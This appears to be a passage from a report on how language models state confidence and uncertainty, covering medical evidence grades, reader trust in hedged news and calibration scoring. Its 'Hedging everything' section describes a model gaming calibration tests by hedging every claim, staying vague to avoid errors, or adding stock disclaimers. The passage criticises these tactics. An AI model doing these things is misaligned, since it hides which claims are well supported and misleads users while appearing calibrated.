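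*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether models can state the grade. The study gave 22 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, one-sentence medical claims and asked them to choose one of the four levels. Sixteen models gave usable answers without worked examples. Their median accuracy was 22%, slightly worse than the 25% expected from random guessing, and the grades they stated had almost no correlation with the official ones (median −0.03).

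This result is less damning than it sounds because the test was close to impossible. Of the 20,611 graded claims, 19,870 came from a database of individual trials, and their grades depended on how each trial ranked for quality within the database. A model that saw only a sentence about the result had no good way to know how carefully the researchers had run the trial. Only 346 claims came from official recommendations. The other 395 described practices that a trial had since overturned. These claims kept the grade they seemed to deserve before that trial, so a model that called such a practice poorly supported would have been marked wrong.

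Part of the information was available, though. A simple program trained on the models' internal activity predicted the right grade about 47% of the time. It seems to have relied mostly on vocabulary, because another program that used only words and letter sequences did better. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the first kind of program on two grading systems and tested it on a third, it did no better than chance. It had probably learned how each source writes rather than what makes evidence strong.

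Developers could train a model using Cochrane's certainty grades as the answer key. They would give the model the studies behind a conclusion, ask how certain Cochrane's reviewers are about it, and reward calibrated answers. Damani and colleagues' method would work for this with little change. The training would cover only questions that experts have already graded, and the model could become only as good as the experts' judgments.

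### How readers respond to doubt

Experiments mostly suggest that readers lose little trust in a source that admits doubt. *Scientific Uncertainty in News Coverage of Cancer Research* (Jensen, 2008) had 601 people read news stories about cancer studies. Readers trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when a story reported the study's limitations, and also when it attributed those limitations to the scientists who had done the research instead of to outside experts. This suggests that a chatbot should keep a caveat together with its attribution, as in "the researchers caution that".

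*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed when a figure was uncertain, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly. Most of the drop came from uncertainty expressed in words rather than as numerical ranges. A range is also more informative, because "between 10% and 20%" shows how far off the estimate might be.

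Readers' responses also depend on the type of uncertainty. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) concludes that error ranges and probabilities usually have positive effects or none, whereas reports of disagreement among experts tend to have negative ones. This is awkward for research agents that combine many sources, because conflicts between studies are often the most important thing to report. Leaving them out might keep readers' trust, but it would mislead them about the evidence.

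Journalists don't seem put off by caution either, since Adams and colleagues found no clear loss of coverage for more careful press releases. But these studies are about news, and most of them measured trust, not understanding. A reader can trust a hedged story and still conclude that wine causes cancer. Chatbot users may also react differently from newspaper readers. In the trivia game described earlier, players usually chose to look up hedged answers, which is the right response to a doubtful answer but wastes time if the answer is reliable.

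### Hedging everything

A developer who cared only about avoiding exaggeration could train a model to put "may" in every sentence. The model would rarely overstate a finding, and it would pass some tests of calibration. Suppose it makes 100 claims about medicines. Half have strong support, and 95% of those are true. The other half have weak support, and 45% of those are true. If the model writes "probably" before every claim, and readers take this to mean a 70% chance of being true, its calibration error is 0 because 70 of the claims are true, but readers can't tell which claims have strong support.

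The Brier score, which is the average squared error (lower is better), detects this problem. A model with 70% confidence in everything scores 0.21. A model that gave 95% to the first group and 45% to the second would also have a calibration error of 0, but its Brier score would be about 0.15. This is one reason to train with a scoring rule rather than calibration error alone. Band and colleagues checked for the same problem by plotting accuracy against confidence, and found that their model used a wide range of confidence levels.

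A model can also avoid errors by being vague. In the biographies, the version that Band and colleagues trained to express confidence made more accurate claims than a version trained only for accuracy. They attribute this to its claims being less precise and therefore easier to get right. For example, "He worked for several racing teams" is more likely to be correct than a list of the teams, but it is less useful.

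In medicine, another form of empty caution is the stock disclaimer. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives the lowest mark, 1, to an answer that expresses false certainty about an ambiguous case. An answer that just adds "please consult a doctor" gets a 2. To earn a 4, an answer must match its confidence to the evidence and separate what is established from what is uncertain or missing. The rubric judges one case at a time and doesn't measure calibration, but it catches empty disclaimers, which calibration tests miss because adding the same disclaimer to every answer doesn't change the stated probabilities.

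Copying every hedge from the paper would not solve this either, because in most fields nearly every paper has some. A more useful summary would give the reason for the doubt. For the diabetes drug summarized as "effective and safe", a model could write that the trial lasted 26 weeks and compared the drug only with a placebo. That takes more words than "may be effective", but readers learn what the trial did not test.
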